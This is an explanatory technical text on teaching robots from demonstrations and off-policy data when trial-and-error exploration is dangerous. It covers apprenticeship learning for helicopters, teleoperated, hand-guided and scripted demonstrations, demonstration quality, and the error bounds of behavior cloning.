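# Learning Robot Control from Demonstrations and Off-Policy Data When Exploration Is Dangerous

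## Why some robots cannot learn by trial and error

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data. In older practice, an engineer would have programmed every movement. Robot learning has two main branches. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and an algorithm fits the robot's behavior to the recording. The expert may be a person, a hand-written controller or a planner (software that computes a path to a goal). In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives a numerical score for what happened, and an algorithm adjusts its behavior to raise the score.

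Standard reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which suits a board game much better than a robot whose errors can damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure people. These robots learn mostly from demonstrations and data from other sources, and do little experimenting of their own.

### The basic terms, on one robot arm

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench picks a screwdriver from a tray and sets it down beside the person working there. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the screwdriver and the person's hand. Cameras and other sensors usually capture only part of it. An *action* is one command to the motors, and this arm issues 50 a second. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, such as +1 when the screwdriver is in the right place or a large negative number if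 the arm hits someone.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in a run. If fetching the screwdriver takes 20 seconds, T is 1,000. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the run, often counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones.

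### What exploration costs a machine

An algorithm that always repeats the best action found so far may never find a better one, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose value is uncertain. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. At ε = 0.05, the arm on the workbench would make two or three random movements every second.

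Q-learning, a classic method that estimates the future reward of each action, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). For a robot arm, that would include swinging at full speed while someone's hand is in the way.

Even a low chance of damage per action can cause frequent damage, because a robot makes so many decisions. If one action in 10,000 does damage and the arm makes 50 decisions a second, it does damage every 200 seconds on average, or 18 times an hour. If the damaging actions occur independently of one another, about one 20-second run in ten contains at least one. Limiting the arm to one damaging action in a thousand hours would require a chance per decision of about one in 180 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same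 point with a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn.

Random motion also wears a robot out, even without a crash. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, studied LEO, a two-legged walking robot in Delft whose gears failed faster early in learning, when its movements were mostly random. Changing the algorithm to reduce the random jerking raised the predicted time between gear failures 108-fold and barely harmed learning in simulation. Wear is therefore partly solvable, but Meijdam also noted that the robot has to visit harmful states before it can learn to avoid them, and smoother motion does not remove that source of stress.

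Some robots can learn by trial and error without much risk. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot for this purpose, with oversized motors and joints that cannot drive the legs into each other. It learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. Under one of the two algorithms, it chose at random among eight preset leg movements about a quarter of the time. The team cut the opening phase of purely random commands from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly to protect the hardware. A leg still broke during one run, but the repair took only ten minutes. Errors do little harm when the robot is small, cheap (about $2,200 in parts) and alone in its arena. Lupu and colleagues expect that more complex robots could need far more effort.

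Many teams avoid damaging robots by doing the trial and error in a simulator. *SLAC* (2025) describes a method that explores in simulation first, with penalties for large commands, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force, because learning with no notion of safety can do irreversible damage on a real robot. But simulators only approximate the real world. In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues, policies earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet, which did not move the real robot anywhere. After fixing the simulator, they tested ten policies on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

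### Whose data the robot learns from

A robot that should not explore by random trial needs another source of experience, and researchers usually classify methods by where their data come from. *On-policy* data come from the policy being trained. Each update changes that policy slightly, so an on-policy method has to run the robot again to collect new data. *Off-policy* data come from any other source, such as a person operating the robot, a script, or an earlier version of the policy. *Offline* reinforcement learning is the strict case of off-policy learning, in which the algorithm gets a fixed dataset and the robot collects nothing new during training.

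According to Gammelli and colleagues, on-policy methods are simpler and tend to be more reliable, while off-policy methods are less stable and often slower to converge. But off-policy methods can learn from recordings of human demonstrators and conventional controllers, which are available even when it is too dangerous for the robot to explore.

An off-policy algorithm can still explore dangerously. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that began with four minutes of random commands on the Open Ant, is off-policy. The term describes which data an algorithm can use, not how the data were collected. In *predominantly off-policy* learning, most of the data come from people, controllers and older policies. The current policy adds a small share late in training, when it is already fairly competent. Usually a person is ready to take over, or a safety filter checks each action before it reaches the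 motors.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

A robot that learns from someone else's data may end up in situations the data don't cover. This common problem is called *distribution shift*, and it has two causes that require different remedies.

The policy's own actions can cause the shift. Suppose the arm has learned from a hundred smooth demonstrations and reaches a centimeter too far to the left. No demonstration shows the tray from there, so the arm's next command is a little worse and takes it further off. Gammelli and colleagues describe how these small prediction errors accumulate until the robot has to make decisions in situations the expert never visited. This is called compounding error, and the section on behavior cloning shows how fast it grows.

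A robot's environment can also change by itself. Someone swaps the tray, the afternoon sun reaches the bench, or a left-handed colleague takes over the shift. The Open Ant had a similar problem within single experiments. Walking wore holes in its feet and ground fine dust off the wooden floor, and the dust changed the friction under its steps.

We can distinguish a shift caused by the policy from a change in the world by imagining the expert back at the controls. The shift caused by the policy would disappear, because the expert would steer back to familiar states, but a slippery floor would still be slippery. The policy's errors change how often each state x occurs, while a change in the world alters what the sensors show in a given state, or the probability p(x′ | x, u) that action u in state x leads to state x′. More data from the robot's own mistakes can correct the shift caused by the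 policy, but it can't show the robot how to handle a floor that nobody has walked on yet.

### Abbeel and Ng: learning without deliberate exploration

*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) analyzes mathematically how well a robot can learn from a teacher without deliberate exploration, a question motivated by helicopter flight. The best theoretical guarantees of the time belonged to E³, an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that deliberately steers a system toward states the algorithm cannot yet predict. For an autonomous helicopter, these include the states just before a crash, and in a chemical plant they may include an explosion. Abbeel and Ng's group at Stanford had its first crash when a human pilot explored the helicopter's limits by pushing the sticks through their extreme ranges, until the rotor head disintegrated in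 mid-air.

Their alternative is a loop:

1. A teacher demonstrates the task several times, and the system records every state and action.
2. From all the data so far, an algorithm fits a model of the dynamics, meaning how the next state depends on the current state and action.
3. Reinforcement learning or another planning method finds a near-optimal policy inside that model.
4. The real machine flies this policy. If it scores about as well as the teacher, the loop ends. If not, the new flight data join the rest and the loop returns to step 2.

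No step tries an action merely to see what happens. Each flight is the best attempt that the current model allows.

A demonstration is so useful because it shows the learner where to search. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on the paper, explains that if only one sequence of actions reaches the goal, a learner can memorize it from a single demonstration, but finding it by chance takes time exponential in its length. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences. The method in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this idea, replaying successful stretches of a demonstration whenever the robot stops making progress.

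Abbeel and Ng proved that their loop works for any tolerance α and any small probability δ. Given enough demonstrations and enough test flights per round, the loop has a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending with a policy whose expected total reward is at most α below the teacher's. The number of rounds grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the horizon, the largest reward and the size of the problem.

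The proof uses a lemma about model error. Suppose a model's predictions are off by at most d wherever a policy usually goes, and the policy leaves that region with probability at most η. Then the model's forecast of the total reward is off by at most T²·d·R + η·T·R, where R is the largest reward per step. A model can therefore be inaccurate in most situations and still predict a policy's total reward well, provided the policy mostly stays where the model is accurate.

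The demonstrations make the model accurate where the teacher flies, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly and continues to do so as more data come in. The new policy is the best one in the model, so its predicted score is at least as high as the teacher's, or nearly so because the planning is only near-optimal. If the new policy then does clearly worse than the teacher in real flight, its predicted score must have been too high. By the lemma, the policy must have a real chance of reaching states and actions where the model is wrong. Test flights record those states and actions, and the next model improves there. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no relevant errors left.

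So exploration has not vanished. The failed attempts do the exploring.

The result holds only if the designer knows the reward, the horizon and the distribution of starting states, and the system records the full state. The dynamics must also either have a finite number of states and actions or be continuous and obey x(t+1) = Aφ(x(t)) + Bu(t) + noise, where φ is a known set of features of the state and only the matrices A and B are unknown. The proof only needs early data that make the model accurate for at least one good policy, so the teacher can give many bad demonstrations as long as a few are good.

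The theorem only limits how many rounds can fail, so it does not guarantee that the helicopter will stay in the air. The limit is also very loose. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula in the proof allows about eight trillion rounds. More importantly, the theorem counts failures without regard to how much damage each one does. It assumes that every trial begins from the same distribution of starting states, but a wrecked helicopter cannot start another trial until it is repaired. Abbeel and Ng supported their claim that best-attempt policies are gentler than exploratory ones with experience rather than proof. They had flown many dozens of best-attempt policies, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the human pilot did.

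### What the helicopters achieved

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls in place, "tic-toc" (the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail toward the ground) and "chaos" (it flips repeatedly while spinning about its own vertical axis). An expert pilot flew each maneuver about ten times with a helicopter weighing about 5 kg, and the team kept roughly the best five demonstrations. No single attempt was perfect, so an algorithm used these demonstrations to infer the path the pilot had been aiming for, and corrected the dynamics model along that path. Teaching a new maneuver took less than an hour. The helicopter flew the learned tic-toc trajectory on the first attempt, after the team had repeatedly failed to write one by hand.

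Step 4 of the loop also reduced the tracking error. On the first autonomous run of a full airshow, the helicopter strayed from its intended path by 3.29 m (root mean square). Adding its own flight data to the model cut this error to 1.75 m. The group also tested 25 landings with the engine off, in which the controller must use the energy stored in the rotor at the right moment, and all of them ended without damage.

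The theorem explains less of this than one might hope, because it requires that some setting of the parameters make the model exactly right. Abbeel and colleagues called that "highly unlikely" for a real helicopter, whose airflow their model left out. The loop still worked, but the evidence for that is experimental and limited to this helicopter. The method also still needed some exploration, and a skilled pilot did this risky part. To provide data for the first crude model, the pilot flew for 20 minutes and deliberately included abrupt inputs on each stick, because these reduce the amount of data needed.

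The helicopter work also shows why task success, robustness and safety should be judged separately. The 25 landings are evidence of *success at the task*. There was less evidence of *robustness*, the ability to cope with changed conditions. The controllers tolerated wind, sometimes with worse performance, but the team did not formally analyze what a change in mass, engine or air density would do. *Safety*, the avoidance of harm even when the policy is wrong, came from a safety pilot rather than from the learning. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, and letting go gave the pilot the controls back.

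## Where demonstrations come from: people, hand-written controllers and planners

The pilot in the Stanford helicopter experiments flew by radio transmitter while a computer recorded the stick movements and the helicopter's response. Most robot demonstrations still come from a person operating the robot remotely. A person can also move a robot arm by hand, and a script or planner can replace the person. The choice affects what the recording contains, how much it costs, how risky it is to make, and which situations it leaves out.

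### Teleoperation

In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot through a device such as a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second, passive arm whose movements the robot copies. The system records camera images, joint positions and commands. The learned policy later sends the same kind of commands through the same robot controller, so the data need no conversion.

The main burden of collecting demonstrations from people is labor. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of this kind, with 134,806 runs of 195 tasks on a two-armed robot. Its 3,553 hours of recordings equal about two years of full-time work for one person, not counting resetting the scene between runs. Remote control also slows people down. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach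 Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks. Wrapping a cable around a fixture took them about 24 seconds when they guided the arm by hand, but more than a minute with a joystick or hand gestures.

The operator can stay out of the robot's reach and watch every movement, but a recording made by a person may still be unsafe to replay. Vanc and colleagues made 168 recordings across the three teaching methods and judged that replaying about 4 percent of them could damage the robot or the task board.

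Some teams record demonstrations without a robot. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people did the tasks with a hand-held gripper, and software reconstructed the gripper's path. About 10 percent of the recordings were unusable. Collecting demonstrations this way cannot damage a robot, but the data contain no joint angles or motor commands.

### Guiding the arm by hand

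In *kinesthetic teaching*, the motors support the arm's weight while a person pushes the arm through the task. The system records where the arm went, but it has no commands to record because the person moved the arm by hand.

In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) recovered the commands by resetting the scene and having the robot replay the path. The action at time t is the recorded position minus the robot's current position, a(t) = p_demo(t) − p(t). The replay also gives camera images without the demonstrator's hand in them.

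This works well when the robot moves through free air but badly when it has to press on something. The controller in this study acts like a spring, pushing harder the further the gripper is from its commanded position. When a person demonstrates pressing a sanitizer pump, the recording includes where the pump stopped but not how hard they pressed, so a robot that aims for that position hardly presses at all. Li and colleagues replayed such runs a second time and added the error from the first replay to the command. The robot could then press the pump, but the recorded actions became jerky. A force sensor doesn't easily solve the problem because it also measures the teacher's pushing. In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), this made the force readings useless.

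To compare the methods, Li and colleagues had one person record 100 runs of each task with each method, then trained the same kind of policy on each set. Hand guiding gave the best policies for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but did poorly on the sanitizer pump. Hand-guided actions were more consistent from run to run, while teleoperation covered more varied states. Mixing a few hand-guided runs with more virtual-reality runs raised success by 20 percent on average over a single method. The evidence for this is thin, since on the glass task the policy trained on the mixture succeeded 75 percent of the time, only one trial out of 20 better than the policy trained on 100 hand-guided runs.

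Hand guiding puts a person within reach of a powered machine, so it needs safe access and a control mode in which the arm yields to a push. It is also hard physical work. Most of the twelve students in Li and colleagues' study preferred hand guiding for a single task but would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset.

### Hand-written scripts

A scripted controller goes through fixed phases: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, lift, carry, release. An engineer writes and debugs the script once, and every further run takes little extra work. Runs in a simulator put no hardware at risk, but on a real robot a bug in the script can repeat the same damage in every run. The recording is complete and exact, but the script only covers situations the engineer foresaw.

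A script usually needs the object's exact position. In a simulator, it can read that position directly from memory, but the real robot will have to estimate it from a camera.

### Planners and privileged information

Some planners work out the whole path in advance. Others, called model-predictive controllers, plan a short way ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Either kind may be too slow to run on the robot, or may need *privileged information*, which the teacher has during training but the learned policy will lack when it acts.

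*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) describes a drone that learned from such a teacher. In simulation, a planner computed paths from the exact three-dimensional shape of the surroundings and the exact position and motion of the drone. The student network learned to produce similar paths from noisy depth images, like those a real drone gets from its stereo camera. The planner could provide unlimited demonstrations without endangering a real drone. The trained network then flew a real drone through natural and human-made environments at 10 m/s and did better than conventional obstacle avoidance, according to *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023).

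The teacher's extra knowledge can also make it impossible to copy. Suppose a planner knows which of two closed drawers holds the screwdriver, and always opens the right one. The student sees two identical drawers. If s is the full state, o is what the student observes and μ(a | s) is the teacher's probability of taking action a, the best that the student can learn is

π(a | o) = Σₛ p(s | o) · μ(a | s),

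the teacher's behavior averaged over every state that would look the same. With the screwdriver equally often in each drawer, the student opens the wrong one half the time. If it outputs a single action and trains on squared error, it does worse and reaches for the space between them. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable". *RAIL* (2026) describes the resulting shortfall as irreducible, so more demonstrations don't remove it. The planner also never opens an empty drawer, so no demonstration shows the student that it should try the other one.

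Researchers have tried to close this gap by changing either the teacher or the student. *RAIL* restricts the teacher to information the student can recover from its own observations. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives the student a memory of earlier observations and a plan computed before the run starts. *Racing the Clock* (2026) varies how much information the planner has, comparing a route planned with full information about an object's location against a room-by-room search under uncertainty. All three start from the view that the highest-scoring planner may not be the best teacher.

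### Missing recoveries

Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, good planners make even fewer, and teams tend to discard failed runs. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recovery behavior in only 3.68 percent of the runs in DROID, a large public dataset of teleoperated runs. A policy trained on runs with few mistakes has hardly any examples of what to do after one, when errors begin to compound.

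Hu and colleagues think this helps explain why imitation levels off well short of perfect performance. Leading policies trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations succeeded in hanging a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75 percent of the time. Adding more error-free demonstrations doesn't fill this gap. If the recordings include deliberate mistakes, a policy that copies everything will copy the mistakes along with the recoveries, so the recording should start just after the error. Hu and colleagues did this by letting the policy make the error and then having a person take over, which is a form of correction during operation. Another option, covered in the section on continuous motion, is to disturb the expert with noise while recording its corrections.

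### How human and scripted data differ

Researchers like scripts because they take little effort to run and are repeatable, but results from scripted data often fail to carry over to human data. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, propose three reasons. Human runs are narrow, with smooth movements that stay close to a few paths. People also rely on memory, so they may act differently in the same state depending on what happened a few seconds earlier. Finally, human runs vary in strategy, such as which side of an object to grasp.

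Unlike human demonstrators, many older scripts and policies trained by reinforcement learning drive the motors at the limits of the allowed range, so their actions pile up at −1 and +1. Others add Gaussian noise, a fresh random disturbance at every step, which spreads the actions out and weakens the link between consecutive actions. Park and Levine found these differences when they plotted actions from two older benchmarks beside a human dataset, but the datasets came from different robots, so the exact values are not comparable.

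### OCBench: scripts that move more like people

Park and Levine then built OCBench, a simulated benchmark whose scripts imitate these properties. For each phase of a task, the script picks random points for the gripper to pass through and joins them with a spline, a smooth curve whose direction and speed don't change abruptly at the points. The script varies the grasp angle, speed, path curvature and overall strategy from run to run, and the fastest runs are about twice as fast as the slowest. It also occasionally makes mistakes and recovers from them.

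The 28 tasks cover five settings:

- moving and stacking blocks (8 tasks)
- a chamber with a drawer, a window and locks (7)
- a puzzle in which each switch also flips its neighbors (6)
- the Tower of Hanoi (6)
- bowling (1)

The simulated arm receives 50 commands a second, and the longest runs last about 7,000 steps. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, which is more than an hour of robot time every second. At that rate, it would match the 3,553 hours of ABC-130K in less than an hour.

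OCBench's imitation of human demonstrations seems to work, judging by its effects on training. Networks of modest size are enough for simple block tasks in older benchmarks, but OCBench's equivalent tasks benefit from networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, as human data does. Policies that choose one action at a time mostly fail on the OCBench tasks, a result discussed in the section on continuous motion.

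### When more data lowers performance

Robot policies often keep improving after their *validation loss*, the error on examples held out of training, starts to rise. In most machine learning, engineers stop training at that point because the network is *overfitting*, or memorizing its training examples. In OCBench, Park and Levine found that policies did much worse at the point of lowest validation loss than after further training. Allshire and colleagues also saw performance on real robots keep improving while validation loss rose.

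Park and Levine trained policies on 10,000 and 50,000 runs of a block task, and on 10,000 and 30,000 runs of a chamber task. Surprisingly, the smaller dataset gave slightly better policies in both tasks, and the difference was statistically significant across four independently drawn datasets of each size. Researchers had reported such reversals earlier in driving and robotics, but they suspected that the larger datasets had a different mix of situations. That can't explain the OCBench result, because the same script with the same settings generated both the smaller and larger datasets.

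Park and Levine considered three explanations:

1. *The loss measures the wrong thing.* These policies turn random noise into actions over several steps, and the training loss scores those steps rather than the final action. The error in the final action did track performance better. But it leveled off while performance was still rising, and it could not account for the reversal.
2. *The network is too small for the larger dataset.* Networks four times larger, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal.
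3. *Memorizing keeps the robot on familiar ground.* An overfitted policy may follow the most similar recorded run closely, and so drift less into states that the data don't cover.

The first two explanations are therefore insufficient. The third is still open and has only indirect support. In a separate test, Park and Levine compared the policy's actions with those the script would have taken in the states the policy reached. This error predicted success better than the error on recorded states. The effect of dataset size is small and comes from simulation, so it doesn't justify discarding data, but it does mean that five times as many runs from the same source may bring no improvement.

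### Quality against quantity

The best-known comparison of demonstrators is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the robomimic benchmark with three kinds of data. One experienced operator recorded 200 runs per task. Six operators, two each of good, adequate and poor skill, recorded 50 runs each. The machine-generated data came from a reinforcement learning algorithm saved at regular stages of its training, so they mix good and bad behavior. The table gives success rates in simulation, in percent, first for a network that sees only the current moment and then for one with a memory of earlier moments.

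| Task | Machine-generated | One skilled operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 65 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Move a can | 65 / 69 | 95 / 100 | 86 / 100 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | none | 79 / 84 | 53 / 78 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | none | 17 / 71 | 11 / 65 |

On every task, training on the skilled operator's 200 runs worked at least as well as training on the mixed group's 300. Memory helped most on the long hammer task, which fits the claim that human actions depend on the past. The low scores with machine-generated data aren't evidence against scripts, because the algorithm produced many of those runs before it performed well. BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, did better with those runs and lifted the cube 91 percent of the time. But it succeeded only 50 percent of the time on the nut task when trained on the skilled operator's runs.

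The effect of poor demonstrations depends on the learner. Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 runs by the worst operators to 100 by the best on the nut task. The success rate of the network without memory fell from 59 to 47 percent, while that of the network with memory rose from 66 to 73 percent.

Later work has made "quality" harder to define. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's success rate, and use the estimates to select runs. On robomimic's mixed-operator data, about 15 percent of the runs were enough for lifting the cube and fewer than a third for the hammer task, but removing almost any run hurt performance on the nut task. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a related estimate to filter out failed and poor runs, and reports gains over earlier filters of up to 23.2 percent on robomimic and 30.0 percent on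 a real robot.

Demonstrations that look good can also teach a fragile method. In another test by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on all the data failed every time. A filter that favored consistent demonstrations kept too many of the sliding runs, and its policy still slid the bin. Choosing demonstrations by their effect on success raised the success rate to 84 percent or more, but it required 25 trial runs on the robot, all of them failures, which would be unacceptable with a helicopter.

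The variety of places and objects in the demonstrations matters too. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place, were enough for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time in new places with new objects. Beyond a certain number, more demonstrations in the same place added little.

### What a hand-coded expert can guarantee

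An engineer can test a script thoroughly and sometimes prove that it obeys a speed limit or stays out of a forbidden zone, in which case all its demonstrations will too. A script can also provide an action for any state its rules cover, which makes it useful as a teacher while the robot is operating.

A policy trained on a controller's demonstrations is not necessarily as reliable as the controller. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) used a script that solved a simulated pick-and-place task essentially every time. Policies trained on its clean runs succeeded only 63 to 72 percent of the time. They had only a noisy estimate of the object's position, while the script had access to the true position.

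A policy trained on a script's demonstrations can also learn the script's errors. When Bedi altered 40 percent of the demonstrations so that the gripper opened too early, success fell from 63 to 36 percent, and the best of seven automatic filters raised it only to 48 percent. Shaky movements and demonstrations cut short did less damage, and the best filter almost fully repaired it, though results varied widely between training runs. Random shaking partly averages out over many demonstrations, but early release does not, because it always pushes the policy in the same direction. The study was small and simulated, and Bedi added the defects deliberately, but a bug in a real script would be just as systematic.

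A safety rule can also be missing from the data. Suppose the script for the arm on the workbench stops the arm whenever a hand comes within 30 cm, and nobody reaches in during the recordings. No demonstration shows the arm stopping, so a policy cannot learn the rule from them. Even with some stops in the data, the policy learns only an approximation of the rule, and may stop at 25 cm or fail to detect a gloved hand. To keep the 30 cm limit, the engineer has to leave the rule running on the robot as a check on the policy's commands, with a sensor that can detect the hand.

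## Behavior cloning and how its mistakes add up

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. It treats every recorded moment as a separate example, with the robot's observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and trains a network to predict that answer. Suppose, to keep the mathematics simple, that the policy observes the full state s and gives each action a a probability π(a | s). Training then minimizes the *logarithmic loss*,

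L(π) = −(1/nT) · Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all T steps of all n demonstrations. The loss is zero if the policy gives probability 1 to everything the expert did, and it grows without limit as the probability of an expert action approaches zero. Policies that output a single motor command usually minimize the squared distance to the expert's command instead. That amounts to the same thing if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

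A low training loss means that the policy predicts the expert's actions well in states the expert visited. Engineers usually check this on held-out demonstrations, but the expert produced those too. Neither loss measures how well the policy does in states it reached through its own actions, which is why the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot is acting.

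### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse than the expert such a policy can be. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The expert, π*, always takes the same action in the same state. Then

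J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Start the expert and the policy in the same state and let every random event turn out the same way for both. As long as they choose the same actions, their runs are identical and cost the same.
2. Let ε(t) be the probability that the policy would disagree with the expert at step t of an expert run. Until the first disagreement, the policy is still in the expert's states, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε(t).
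3. After that, the policy may be in states the expert never visits, and ε tells us nothing about its behavior there. At worst, it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, T − t + 1 steps in all, while the expert would have paid nothing.
4. The extra cost is therefore at most the sum of ε(t) · (T − t + 1) over all steps. Each bracket is at most T and the ε(t) add up to Tε, which gives T²ε.

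One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps each mistake can affect. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in step 4 is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half the bound.

### When the first slip cannot be undone

Suppose the policy has a chance ε of slipping at each step, and the first slip ruins the rest of the run. By step t, it has slipped with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding these probabilities over all T steps gives the expected number of steps lost,

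T − (1 − ε) · (1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε.

Consider a cloned policy that picks the right action 99.9 percent of the time in states the demonstrator visits, so ε = 0.001, on a task of T = 100 steps. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. If it could correct each mistake at once, it would lose only Tε = 0.1 steps.

| Error rate ε | Steps T | Runs with a slip | Steps lost if each slip is corrected at once | Steps lost if the first slip is permanent |
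|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | 1 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |

The arm on the workbench makes 1,000 decisions while fetching a screwdriver. With an error rate of ε = 0.001, it would lose more than a third of the run on average if it could never recover from a mistake. Its error rate would have to be ten times lower for it to lose the same share as in the 100-step task.

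One mistake can do lasting harm even when nothing breaks. Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game with two buttons, in which the correct button depends on a picture and on the previous correct answer. The learner takes its own last press as the previous answer. After one wrong press, following the correct rule produces more wrong presses until a second mistake puts the learner back on track. The expert never made a mistake, so no demonstration shows how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for a problem of this kind. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step over T = 100 steps, it gives 4.7 mistakes, nearly as many as if the learner never recovered from its first mistake.

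### Why recoverability matters more than the error rate alone

In the table, a policy that slips once in 100 steps but corrects itself immediately loses one step, on average, in a 100-step run. A policy that slips a tenth as often but never recovers loses almost five, so an engineer who compared only error rates would choose the worse policy.

Ross and colleagues measure recoverability with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that

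J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′,

where ε′ is the error rate in the states that the *policy* visits. To see why, start with a run controlled entirely by the expert and hand it over to the policy one step at a time. Each handover matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then adds at most u. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small however long the task is, and the loss grows only in proportion to T.

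However, behavior cloning controls ε, not ε′. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, connect the two with a number C. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 2 and C = 20, this lowers the bound from 10 steps to 4. If the policy reaches states that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

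Behavior cloning can therefore fail even when the task allows recovery from mistakes. If an arm reaches a centimeter too far to the left, a person could easily correct it, so u is small. But most datasets contain few examples of such corrections, so the cloned policy may never recover.

A fall or collision is the worst case because the expert cannot recover from it either. One wrong action can then ruin all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as T, and even the bound based on the policy's own states becomes T²ε′. Demonstrations of recovery don't help here, so the remaining options are to make such actions rarer or to block the unsafe command before it reaches the motors.

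The theorem also understates the damage, since it caps the penalty at 1 per step. A drone that crashes at step 95 of 100 gets a penalty of 6, and one that crashes at step 1 gets 100, though both are wrecked. The chance of at least one slip in a run, which the table also gives, is more useful for judging damage.

### Foster, Block and Misra: counting demonstrations instead of errors

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic bound does not imply that plain cloning is a poor choice for long tasks if training uses the logarithmic loss and the set of candidate policies includes the expert.

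The probability of an entire run is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Minimizing the logarithmic loss on individual actions therefore selects the policy that makes the entire recorded runs most likely. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation and have long known how fast it converges.

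Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate the result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Their bound uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies and δ a small probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy's runs and the expert's runs is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n. The horizon T does not appear in the formula.

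To see why, suppose each of the |Π| candidates is a deterministic rule, and one of them is the expert's. Training keeps only the rules that agree with every demonstration at every step. A rule that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n. With n = log(|Π|/δ)/p demonstrations, the chance that training keeps any rule that departs this often is at most δ. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the learned rule departs from the expert in at most 1.7 percent of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

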